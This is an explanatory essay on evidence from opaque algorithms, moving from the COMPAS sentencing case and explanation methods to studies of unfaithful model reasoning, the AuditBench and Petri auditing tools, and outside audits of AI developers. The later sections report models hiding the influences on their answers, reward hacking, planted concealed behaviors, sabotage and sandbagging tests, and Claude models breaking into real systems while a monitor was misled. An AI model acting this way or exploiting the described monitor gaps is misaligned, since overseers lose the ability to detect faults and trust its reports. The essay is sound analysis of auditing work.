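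The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any background report with a COMPAS assessment must warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores
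- the scores rest on group data, so they identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it on a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating
- its developer intended it for corrections officials, not for sentencing

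These warnings are sensible, but they don't specify how much a judge should discount a score. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a distinction that would be hard to enforce when a judge cites the score among several reasons. After her colleagues refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, Justice Abrahamson wrote more candidly that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem", and that the lawyers had few answers when the justices asked how it worked.

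### ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's reply

Two months before the ruling, ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an analysis of scores it had obtained from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. Its reporters matched the scores to criminal records and checked who had been arrested for a new crime within two years. They counted both medium and high scores as predictions that the person would reoffend.

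| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, but scored medium or high | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Rearrested, but scored low | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Scored medium or high, and rearrested | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica emphasized the first two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that a fair score should mean the same thing for both groups, and the third row shows that the COMPAS score roughly did.

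Both descriptions of the data are correct. The false-positive rate depends on how common rearrest is:

false-positive rate = (rearrested ÷ not rearrested) × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags) × share of reoffenders flagged

In this data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. If COMPAS had been right about 60% of the people it flagged in each group and had flagged 70% of each group's reoffenders, its false-positive rates would still have been about 49% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concludes more generally that no score can satisfy every kind of fairness at once, except in trivial cases.

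ProPublica also made a data-processing error that, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), inflated the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error matters for the third row of the table but has little effect on the first two, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. That finding concerns who is harmed by the program's mistakes and doesn't show how COMPAS arrived at anyone's score.

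### What the treatment of age did to the finding on race

To find out what drove the scores, ProPublica fitted a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the outputs of the target system. To build a surrogate, an analyst first collects cases with the target's outputs and as many of its inputs as possible. The analyst then chooses a form for the surrogate, such as a weighted sum, and a computer adjusts the weights until the surrogate's outputs are as close as possible to the target's. The analyst interprets the final weights as an account of which inputs affect the target's outputs, and how much.

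ProPublica's surrogate was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Using data on 6,172 defendants, it estimated the chance of a medium or high score from race, sex, age, prior offenses, the severity of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. With the other factors held equal, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. Based on the published weights, a white man between 25 and 45 with no prior offenses who faced a felony charge and did not reoffend had about an 18% chance of such a score, and an otherwise identical Black man had about a 26% chance.

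The regression put everyone into one of three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45, so it treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age. The published version of *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) argued that this choice undermined the finding about race.

They began with a formula in Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which adds up several weighted terms. Only two of the terms, current age and age at first arrest, can lower the score. The lowest score at any age should therefore belong to someone with no record before the current arrest, so the lowest scores should show the effect of age alone. Plotted against age, these scores would form a straight line if the formula were accurate, but they formed a curve. The underlying score, before COMPAS converts it to the ten-point scale, fell by about 0.056 a year up to age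 33, by 0.033 a year up to about 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

The curve matters for race because the Black defendants were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants. Both ages fall in ProPublica's middle band, but on the curve the score drops by about 0.34 between them. A regression that doesn't account for age differences within a band may attribute some of their effect to race.

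Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder with four kinds of model, each fitted with and without race. Including race reduced the typical error by only 2% to 3%. In the most accurate pair, the error fell from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

This is a strong criticism of ProPublica's regression, but weaker evidence for the alternative. The team had none of the answers to the 22 questions about work, education and substance abuse that feed into the scores. They had to assume that the lowest scorers had given low-risk answers, and they acknowledged that only the developer could verify their reconstruction. Their criticism doesn't change the error rates in the table. They argued that age could produce the same kind of disparity, and showed that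 a rule predicting rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under had a false-positive rate about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants, which is only about half the gap ProPublica found for COMPAS.

Northpointe's representatives called the equation in the guide a "clearly informal description" for practitioners. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that anyone would take an equation literally. The company did not dispute that age might enter in a transformed way. It also pointed out a mistake in the team's surrogate model, which counted charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. When the team switched to arrests, a link with criminal history that had looked weak in their earlier article became somewhat clearer.

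### How LIME and SHAP explain a single output

A surrogate for the whole program describes its general tendencies, but a defendant usually wants an explanation of his own score. Two widely used methods are designed to explain one output at a time.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains a single case by fitting a small surrogate model around it. The software makes many altered copies of the input, such as the same defendant with fewer arrests or a different age, and runs the target system on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to copies that closely resemble the original. The weights in that sum serve as the explanation. They apply only near this one case, and the analyst has to decide how near, so choosing a wider neighborhood can produce different reasons.

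SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, assigns each input a share of the difference between the output being explained and the average output. Suppose a program scores defendants on age and arrests, with an average score of 3, and gives one young man an 8. It would give him a 5 based on his age alone and a 4 based on his arrests alone. His age adds 2 points if it is counted first (from 3 to 5) and 4 points if it is counted second (from 4 to 8), so its share is the average, 3. His arrests add 1 or 3 points, so their share is 2. The two shares add up to the 5-point difference. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order or estimates that average.

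Most programs can't run with an input missing, so the analyst has to choose how SHAP replaces it. Drawing a replacement at random from the whole population can create unrealistic people, such as an 18-year-old with 30 arrests. Drawing it from similar people avoids that, but SHAP can then give credit to an input the program never uses if that input is correlated with one it does use. Both choices are defensible, and they can give different explanations of the same score.

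Both methods require the ability to run the program, but not access to its code. Loomis could not run it, and the Florida researchers had only a fixed set of past scores.

### Two surrogates that give different reasons

Suppose a program rates 100 people as high or low risk. One analyst's surrogate rates people as high risk if they are under 25, and another's rates them as high risk if they have no job. The last two columns show how often each surrogate matches the program.

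| Group | People | Program rates high | Age rule matches | Job rule matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, no job | 40 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Under 25, has a job | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 25 or over, no job | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 25 or over, has a job | 40 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 51 | 83 | 81 |

The rules match the program about equally well, at 83% and 81%. But if an unemployed 22-year-old got a high rating, one analyst would tell him it was because of his age and the other would say it was because he had no job.

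Both rules could be wrong about how the program works. Suppose it looks only at prior arrests, which neither analyst has on file, and young people and unemployed people in this group happen to have more arrests. The two rules would then predict the ratings fairly well without describing how the program produces them. More data of the same kind might not help much, because the rules agree on 80 of the 100 people. Without the other 20, the two rules would match the program equally often, and the data could not distinguish between them.

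An experiment could show which inputs affect the rating. Someone able to run the program could enter the same person twice, changing only his age, and see that the rating stayed the same. Changing his job would also make no difference, but changing his arrest record could. This is why the working copy of TrueAllele that prosecutors offered in *Anderson* was more useful than a list of past results would have been.

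A surrogate that matches the outputs can predict whom the program will rate as high risk. It can't establish that the program rated someone high because of his age, which he would need to show in a discrimination claim. Cen and colleagues likewise argue that, in litigation generally, many explanations may fit the outputs a party can see, but only some would make anyone liable.

### When the explaining party has an interest in the result

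A company that explains its own system can exploit this ambiguity. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt and colleagues consider a company that wants to use an accurate system and give explanations that nobody can contest. They argue that the company doesn't need to lie. The system has only a coarse and incomplete picture of the world, and even within that picture no explanation of an output is uniquely correct, so the company can choose from many explanations the one that suits it.

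In the invented example, a company worried about an age discrimination suit could publish the job rule and truthfully report that it matches 81% of the ratings. The 22-year-old could not refute it. A developer can also build a system that misleads explanation methods about what drives its outputs.

A court or regulator could choose the method and its settings in advance. That would stop the company from picking a convenient explanation, much as fixing a threshold in advance stops a DNA laboratory from picking a convenient ratio. But the chosen method could still produce a wrong explanation. The opponent could also offer a competing explanation, but as with STRmix and TrueAllele, disagreement alone wouldn't show the court which one to believe.

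A better reply is to test the explanation as a prediction. If the company attributes a person's rating to the lack of a job, then the same person with a job should get a different rating, or at least a different underlying score. However, an opponent with enough access to run this test could examine the system directly, and would need the company's explanation only as a suggestion of where to look. Bordt and colleagues therefore seem right that an interested party's explanation deserves little weight by itself. Their argument is much less of a problem for a developer that uses the same methods to find faults in its own system, since it gains nothing by choosing a flattering answer.

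### Whether language models report their own reasons accurately

Language models can generate plain-English explanations of their answers, and many write out reasoning before they answer. This text is also model output, and it can omit factors that influenced the result, even though it reads like a record of how the model reached its answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When the hint switched a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. They also trained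 a model on tasks with a planted shortcut to a high reward. The model learned to take the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks its reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

If a model mentions a factor that determined its answer only 25% of the time, leaving the factor out is weak evidence that it played no part. Suppose a hint determines half of a model's answers, and the model mentions the hint in 25% of those answers and in none of the others. When the model doesn't mention the hint, the chance that it determined the answer is 0.375/0.875, or about 43%, down from 50%.

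These results may understate how informative written reasoning can be on harder problems, because a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, repeated the experiment in 2025 with hints that took several steps to work out, and found that the models nearly always wrote out the steps when they used the hints. Written reasoning is therefore more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. But a model would not need to work out many of the influences that matter in a legal dispute, such as an applicant's name or age.

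A model's account can also be false rather than incomplete. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school, which always gives the right answer but was not the method the model had used.

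A model's account of its internal state is usually hard to grade because nobody knows the correct answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey avoided this problem by adding a known pattern, such as the one associated with a particular word, to a model's internal activity. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The best-performing model, Claude Opus 4.1, answered correctly about 20% of the time under the most favorable settings.

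Researchers also use a second language model to describe a target model's internal activity in words, which could help AI auditors that search for hidden behavior. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Millicent Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the describing model could do well on existing benchmarks without access to the target's internals, because it could work out the answers from the text the target had been given. Its descriptions could also reflect its own knowledge instead of the target's. A useful test therefore needs a control in which the describing model sees only that text, and questions that can't be answered from the text alone.

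## AuditBench, a test of AI systems that audit other AI systems

A language model's account of its own reasoning can be incomplete or false, so developers also use other AI systems to investigate it. An AI auditor questions the target system over many turns and reports any suspected behavior that the target's developers did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such reports are right by running an AI auditor on 56 language models, each built to have one known hidden behavior. With its best tool, the auditor correctly identified the hidden behavior in 58% of runs.

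### How an AI auditor works

An AI auditor is usually a language model with written instructions and a set of software tools. It sends the target a message and uses the reply to choose its next question. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary of the work, the AuditBench auditor also keeps a log of observations and a list of suspected behaviors, which it narrows down at the end. If the developer allows it, an auditor can also inspect the target's internals, for example by listing the concepts that seem active while the target answers.

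The best-known auditor is Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. A researcher gives it a short "seed instruction" that sets the type of audit. Petri then creates a scenario and acts it out with the model being audited over many turns. If one approach fails, it can roll the conversation back and try another (*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, 2026). Afterwards a second model, the judge, scores the transcript for signs of concerning behavior.

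Anthropic automated this work because there are far more behaviors worth checking than researchers can test by hand. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that the company has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A target may behave differently if it recognizes a test, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make tests harder to recognize. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Anthropic says an add-on to the version released then runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that the target would have in real use.

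### Anthropic's first auditing agents

AI auditors grew out of a contest for people. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without knowing the objective, which three of them found. A team can do this only once because it then knows the answer, whereas researchers can restart an AI auditor without that knowledge as often as they like.

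In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported results for three such systems. The first played the same game as the human teams and won 13% of the time. It tended to stick to its early guesses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The second wrote tests for a behavior a researcher specified, and in 88% of attempts its test distinguished models with the behavior from those without it. The third, a forerunner of Petri, held hundreds of conversations and brought out seven of ten planted behaviors, but a person had to read the transcripts to find them.

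These figures are hard to generalize from. The 42% comes from a single target model, and the researchers had used that game while developing the auditor, which may have raised its score.

### What AuditBench measured

AuditBench contains 56 models to audit, all copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviors in four copies, using either documents that described the behavior or example conversations that displayed it. The behaviors include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. They also trained every copy, some more strongly than others, not to admit to its behavior.

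The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (roughly 19,000 words), then submitted ten guesses about the target's hidden behavior. Another model compared the guesses with the true description, and the run counted as a success if any guess matched. The researchers tested 13 sets of tools, running each set 16 times on every target, for 896 runs per set.

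| What the auditor could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and batches of text continuations | 58.0% |
| Chat and batches of simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and a setting meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

In the most successful tool, a helper model writes up to 100 varied openings, and the target continues each one as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Tools that read the target's internals did worse, though some helped on the easier targets.

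The auditor's success rate varied widely between target models. Across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against admitting it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. The best tool averaged 58.0% mostly because it scored 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models. Its average on the other half of the models must have been about 31%.

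Nobody knows which of these models most resembles a commercial system with a real fault. A developer that quoted the 58% for its own auditor would be applying an error rate from one kind of sample to another, which *Russell* warned against.

The result is also less precise than it looks, because the 16 runs on each model are nearly repeats of the same trial. If all 896 runs were independent, the margin of error on 58% would be about three percentage points. In the extreme case where all runs on a model have the same outcome, there are effectively 56 trials and the margin is about 13 points. The researchers had also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may have raised the scores on those.

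### Why a good tool may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the auditor, by checking whether its output pointed to the hidden behavior. Several tools that did well on this check had little effect on the auditor's performance or made it worse.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered a simpler version of the text-continuation tool, the auditor never used it. In other runs, the auditor had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one planted behavior was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool that reads the target's internals correctly pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor asked only general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

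A tool can also mislead the auditor. When the researchers adjusted a target's internal activity to make it more honest, the target often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the auditor spent its time investigating them. Petri's summaries had a similar effect. Auditors that read them questioned the target only about a third as often, and half of these auditors asked about ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that the others rarely considered. The summaries helped with some behaviors. The auditor caught models that agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it caught models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 of 64, down from 60.

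The 30.9% is not a fair measure of Petri itself, because the researchers used its first version with the standard seed instructions. Those instructions mostly concern opportunities for serious sabotage, and few of the planted behaviors are of that kind. The auditor's setup seems to matter for Petri as well. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri extra material, such as past transcripts of the target, and found no general benefit.

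PCAST's distinction between a valid method and its valid use also applies here, because a validation study of an interpretability tool doesn't show that an AI auditor that uses the tool will reach the right answer.

### Ten guesses and no innocent targets

AuditBench measures only one type of error, the auditor's failure to find a hidden behavior. It can't measure how often the auditor wrongly reports a hidden behavior in a model that has none, because all 56 target models have one. The auditor's instructions also required ten guesses, so it would have had to guess ten hidden behaviors even for a model that had none.

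A run can count as a success even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. If each successful run had exactly one right guess, about 94% of all guesses made with the best tool would count as wrong. Some of those would still be true, because Llama has faults of its own that the researchers did not remove. But a court would give little weight to a fingerprint examiner who named ten people for each print and claimed success when the culprit was among them.

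With ten guesses, an auditor can also succeed by luck. AuditBench's list of 14 behaviors includes five familiar chatbot faults: flattery, agreeing with mistakes, invented citations, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment. An auditor that never contacted the target and submitted those five every time would succeed on 5/14 of the models, or about 36%, the same rate the real auditor achieved with ordinary chat. The real auditor was evidently not doing this, because it missed the models that agree with mistakes in most runs and found the models that protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, though few people would guess that behavior blind. Still, the researchers could have measured how much luck contributed by running the auditor on unaltered Llama and grading its guesses against all 14 behaviors.

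### When a model does the grading

AuditBench needed a model to grade the results because there were more than 11,000 runs. The task is fairly easy, since the grader is given the right answer, but it still has to decide, for example, whether "tells users what they want to hear" matches "defers to users even when they're wrong".

A lenient grader makes the auditor look better. Let s be the true success rate and g the chance that the grader passes a failed run. The measured rate is then

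s + (1 − s) × g

With ten guesses, the grader has ten chances to make this mistake. If it accepts 1% of wrong guesses, independently, it will pass about 10% of failed runs (1 − 0.99^10). A measured success rate of 58% would then mean a true rate of about 54%. Rejecting correct guesses would have the opposite effect, making the measured rate too low. Comparisons between tools are safer because the same grader marked them all. People could check a random sample of a few hundred verdicts to estimate how often the grader makes each kind of mistake.

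Grading is harder when the correct answer isn't known. A Petri judge rates how worrying a transcript is, and its scores mean little without a comparison. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), GPT-5.5 served as both auditor and judge and rated conversations from 1 to 10 for concerning behavior. GPT-4.1 without added training averaged 2.82. Versions that the researchers had trained further averaged between 2.91 and 3.04, so nearly all of each score was present before the training being studied.

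Using one model for several roles adds another risk. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the auditor and as every judge, and one of its three targets was the related DeepSeek V4 Pro. The paper acknowledges that judging within a model family may bias the results. Two models with similar training may also miss the same things.

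### Whether planted behaviors resemble natural ones

Researchers plant behaviors so that they know the right answer, much as DNA laboratories mix samples from known donors. But planted cases may not resemble real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that theirs may be too easy, because brief training on one narrow behavior can leave easily detected traces inside a model. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse. However, most models with natural faults haven't been trained not to admit them, which could make those faults easier to find. The 58% could therefore be too high or too low for real systems.

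The planted behavior may also be weaker than its label suggests. Kane, Jiao and colleagues screened 13 AuditBench models before using them in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026). They decided in advance that a model had to show its documented behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the model it was made from. Seven passed. The six that failed included the models meant to flatter users, to promote themselves and to favor Russia.

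An auditor that finds nothing has not made much of a mistake if the model seldom shows the behavior it is labeled with. This doesn't overturn the main AuditBench results, because Kane and colleagues screened smaller versions built on Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. The original researchers checked their 56 Llama models and found that all showed the planted behavior more strongly than ordinary Llama. That check was less strict than the one in the November paper, which nobody appears to have applied to the Llama models.

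Targets can also have faults that nobody planted. When Sheshadri and colleagues had a model scan 11,060 of the auditor's transcripts, they found that some targets continued past the end of an answer and wrote the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts because of a mistake in the training data. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. Before the repair, the grader would have marked an auditor wrong for correctly reporting this fault.

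Kane and colleagues then tested their method on faults that arose naturally. They train a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behavior and measure how quickly the model picks it up, expecting a model with a hidden tendency to learn faster. One Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. When only 5% of its adjustable settings were trained, it showed this behavior at 64% of the level it reached when all of them were trained. For two behaviors it wasn't known to have, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%. The method works only if the auditor already suspects a particular behavior, and Kane and colleagues say they have not established its false-positive or false-negative rate.

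### Tests that measured false alarms

A few studies have included harmless models. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a shortened version of Anthropic's audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless ones. Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, had two hours to review the output of an AI auditor and classified all five models correctly.

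In its report, the AI auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always noted the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of them into an overall report and average scores. Bowman caught the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. This is good evidence for keeping a person involved, at least with the auditors of early 2026. The test provides little evidence about false alarms because it included only two harmless models. With no errors on either, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate is about 78%.

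Larger samples have given worse results. In *RSI Control* (2026), an AI auditor flagged 68% of models that had been tampered with, but also 36% of 42 benign ones.

Other researchers train a model to describe its own hidden behavior. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave the AuditBench auditor such a tool and reported 59% success, against 53% for the next-best tool. Their comparison used earlier AuditBench figures. They also tried the tool on two models that deliberately underperform on tests, which ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. With the tool, 33.0% of responses from those two models described deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% from similar models that don't do it, so a single such response only about doubles the odds that a model deliberately underperforms. In November, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*,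 improved on an earlier self-description method by 4.7 percentage points on AuditBench, again with a model as grader.

Researchers can also measure false alarms by running an audit on data that contain no real pattern. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) studies audits that search for types of question on which a model makes more mistakes. In each of 50,000 trials, it shuffled the mistakes at random among the questions, so any pattern the audit found had to be false. On one set of questions, the audit reported at least one false pattern 22.6% of the time. Using stricter settings and requiring each pattern to appear in a second batch of questions reduced this to 3.7%, but the audit could then reliably confirm only very large effects, of more than 40 percentage points on those questions. AuditBench's researchers could add a similar check by having a second auditor test each of the ten guesses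 with new questions.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose 10% of systems have a hidden behavior and an auditor finds it 58% of the time. Of 1,000 systems, 100 have a hidden behavior, and the auditor misses 42 of them. If there are no false alarms, the other 900 also get clean reports. A system with a clean report therefore has a 42/942 chance, or about 4.5%, of having a hidden behavior.

A clean report thus lowers the estimated probability of a hidden behavior by a bit more than half. The table shows the result for other detection rates, and for a system that had a 50% chance of having a hidden behavior before the audit.

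| Detection rate | Risk after a clean report, if 10% before | Risk after a clean report, if 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% (hardest AuditBench models, average of all tools) | 8.0% | 44% |
| 35.5% (ordinary chat) | 6.7% | 39% |
| 58.0% (best tool) | 4.5% | 30% |
| 86.6% (best tool on its easiest models) | 1.5% | 12% |

To bring a 10% risk down to 1%, an auditor would have to find about 91% of hidden behaviors.

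The 4.5% risk is probably an underestimate. The AuditBench auditor always made ten guesses, but an auditor that can issue a clean report has to leave out its weaker suspicions. Some of those will be correct, so its detection rate would fall below 58%. False alarms also make a clean report less reassuring. If the auditor still detected 58% of guilty systems but flagged 36% of innocent ones, as in *RSI Control*, only 576 of the 900 innocent systems would get clean reports, and the risk after a clean report would be 42/618, or 6.8%.

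Repeating the audit helps only if the new run could catch what the first one missed. Three independent clean reports would reduce the risk from 10% to about 0.8%. But AuditBench's auditor found some behaviors nearly every time and others almost never. On one model, it detected opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 15 of 16 with a better tool. If an auditor always finds 58% of behaviors and never finds the other 42%, a hundred clean reports reduce the risk no more than one does. A different kind of audit is likely to help more than another run of the same one.

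A report that finds no misbehavior also covers only the situations the auditor created. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, one scenario was meant to test whether a target would misuse a colleague's login details. In several runs the target never came across the details, so those runs did not test whether it would misuse them. An auditor should therefore report how often the target had an opportunity to misbehave.

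Anthropic's own audits have missed serious problems. On July 30, 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. Its tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

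Anthropic first used AI agents to look for exercises with internet access, but the agents overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, which staff found in August. A much wider scan then found nothing else as serious. The company also tried a new AI monitor on the old transcripts. The monitor would have missed the worst incident, in which a model uploaded malicious software to a public repository, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that its environment was simulated.

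## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

Anthropic was checking its own models when it missed those incidents. On December 3, 2026, it and five other AI companies signed a legally nonbinding accord with the White House, agreeing to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An outside auditor has less reason to overlook a problem, but may still depend on the developer for money, information and the AI system that does the auditing.

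### How an oversight body differs from a court

A court mostly has to decide a case on the evidence the parties bring. An oversight body, such as a regulator or a committee of a company's board, can ask for more records, repeat a test with different settings or revisit the question a month later. It can also act on suspicion, for example by delaying a release while someone investigates.

Weak evidence is therefore more useful to an oversight body than to a court. If one system in ten had a hidden fault, an auditor with the detection and false-alarm rates in *RSI Control* (68% and 36%) would flag 392 of every 1,000 systems, but only 68 of those (17%) would be faulty, well short of "more likely than not". Still, a flag raises the estimated probability of a fault from 10% to 17%, which may justify a second test if the test is cheap and the possible harm is large.

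Some of these bodies have much more power than others. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. In the United States, by contrast, a June executive order made early government access voluntary and gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House has also decided not to publish its framework for vetting new models. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the tests are any good.

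An audit also usually has no opposing party with good reason to look for faults, as Anderson's lawyers had with TrueAllele. A developer will dispute a finding that its system is unsafe, but it has no reason to dispute a clean report, and often nobody else sees the evidence. Mistakes in the developer's favor are therefore more likely to go uncorrected than mistakes against it.

### Four levels of assurance

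Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues set out a detailed proposal for outside audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). Several of them work for organizations that evaluate or certify AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

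The proposed audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the system, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm inside the company before any customer uses it. Anthropic's July incidents are a good argument for this broad scope because they happened during internal exercises.

Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the proposal grades them by AI Assurance Level (AAL).

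| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly conclusions about a particular system | Best current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader view of risk across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
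| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across the relevant systems and processes | Greater confidence than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test whether the company is deceiving the auditor | Ruling out materially significant deception | Not yet feasible |

The scale is useful because it makes auditors state how much they took on trust. At the two levels feasible today, even a clean audit can't rule out serious deception by the company.

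More access doesn't guarantee better answers, though. In AuditBench, the tools that read a target's internals did not perform best. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) distinguishes access from evidence in its title. A court would ask how often an auditor with this access reaches the right conclusion, and a high assurance level doesn't establish that rate unless someone has tested the auditor on known cases.

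### The comparison with accountants

Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers, product-testing laboratories and security firms hired to break into their systems. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, to inspect and discipline the firms that audit public companies. An equivalent for AI could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

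The comparison with financial auditing is a good answer to the claim that outsiders can't be trusted with confidential information, but it is less helpful on method. An accountant checks a company's books against detailed accounting rules, and can confirm a bank balance by asking the bank. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies puts "the cart before the horse". There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the existing tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, arguing that its third-party audits depend on prerequisites the blueprint doesn't state.

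Cotra's objection is strongest for questions about a model's hidden tendencies. An auditor can already check more ordinary claims, such as whether a test environment is cut off from the internet. Discovering that Anthropic's test environment was connected required no new science.

AI audits also go out of date faster. An accountant's report covers a past year that can no longer change, but a developer may alter a model or the software around it within days of the audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. They also want automated monitoring between the deeper reviews. AI systems would presumably do some of that monitoring, and they would need testing too.

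### What the White House accord requires

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of safeguards in the two-page document:

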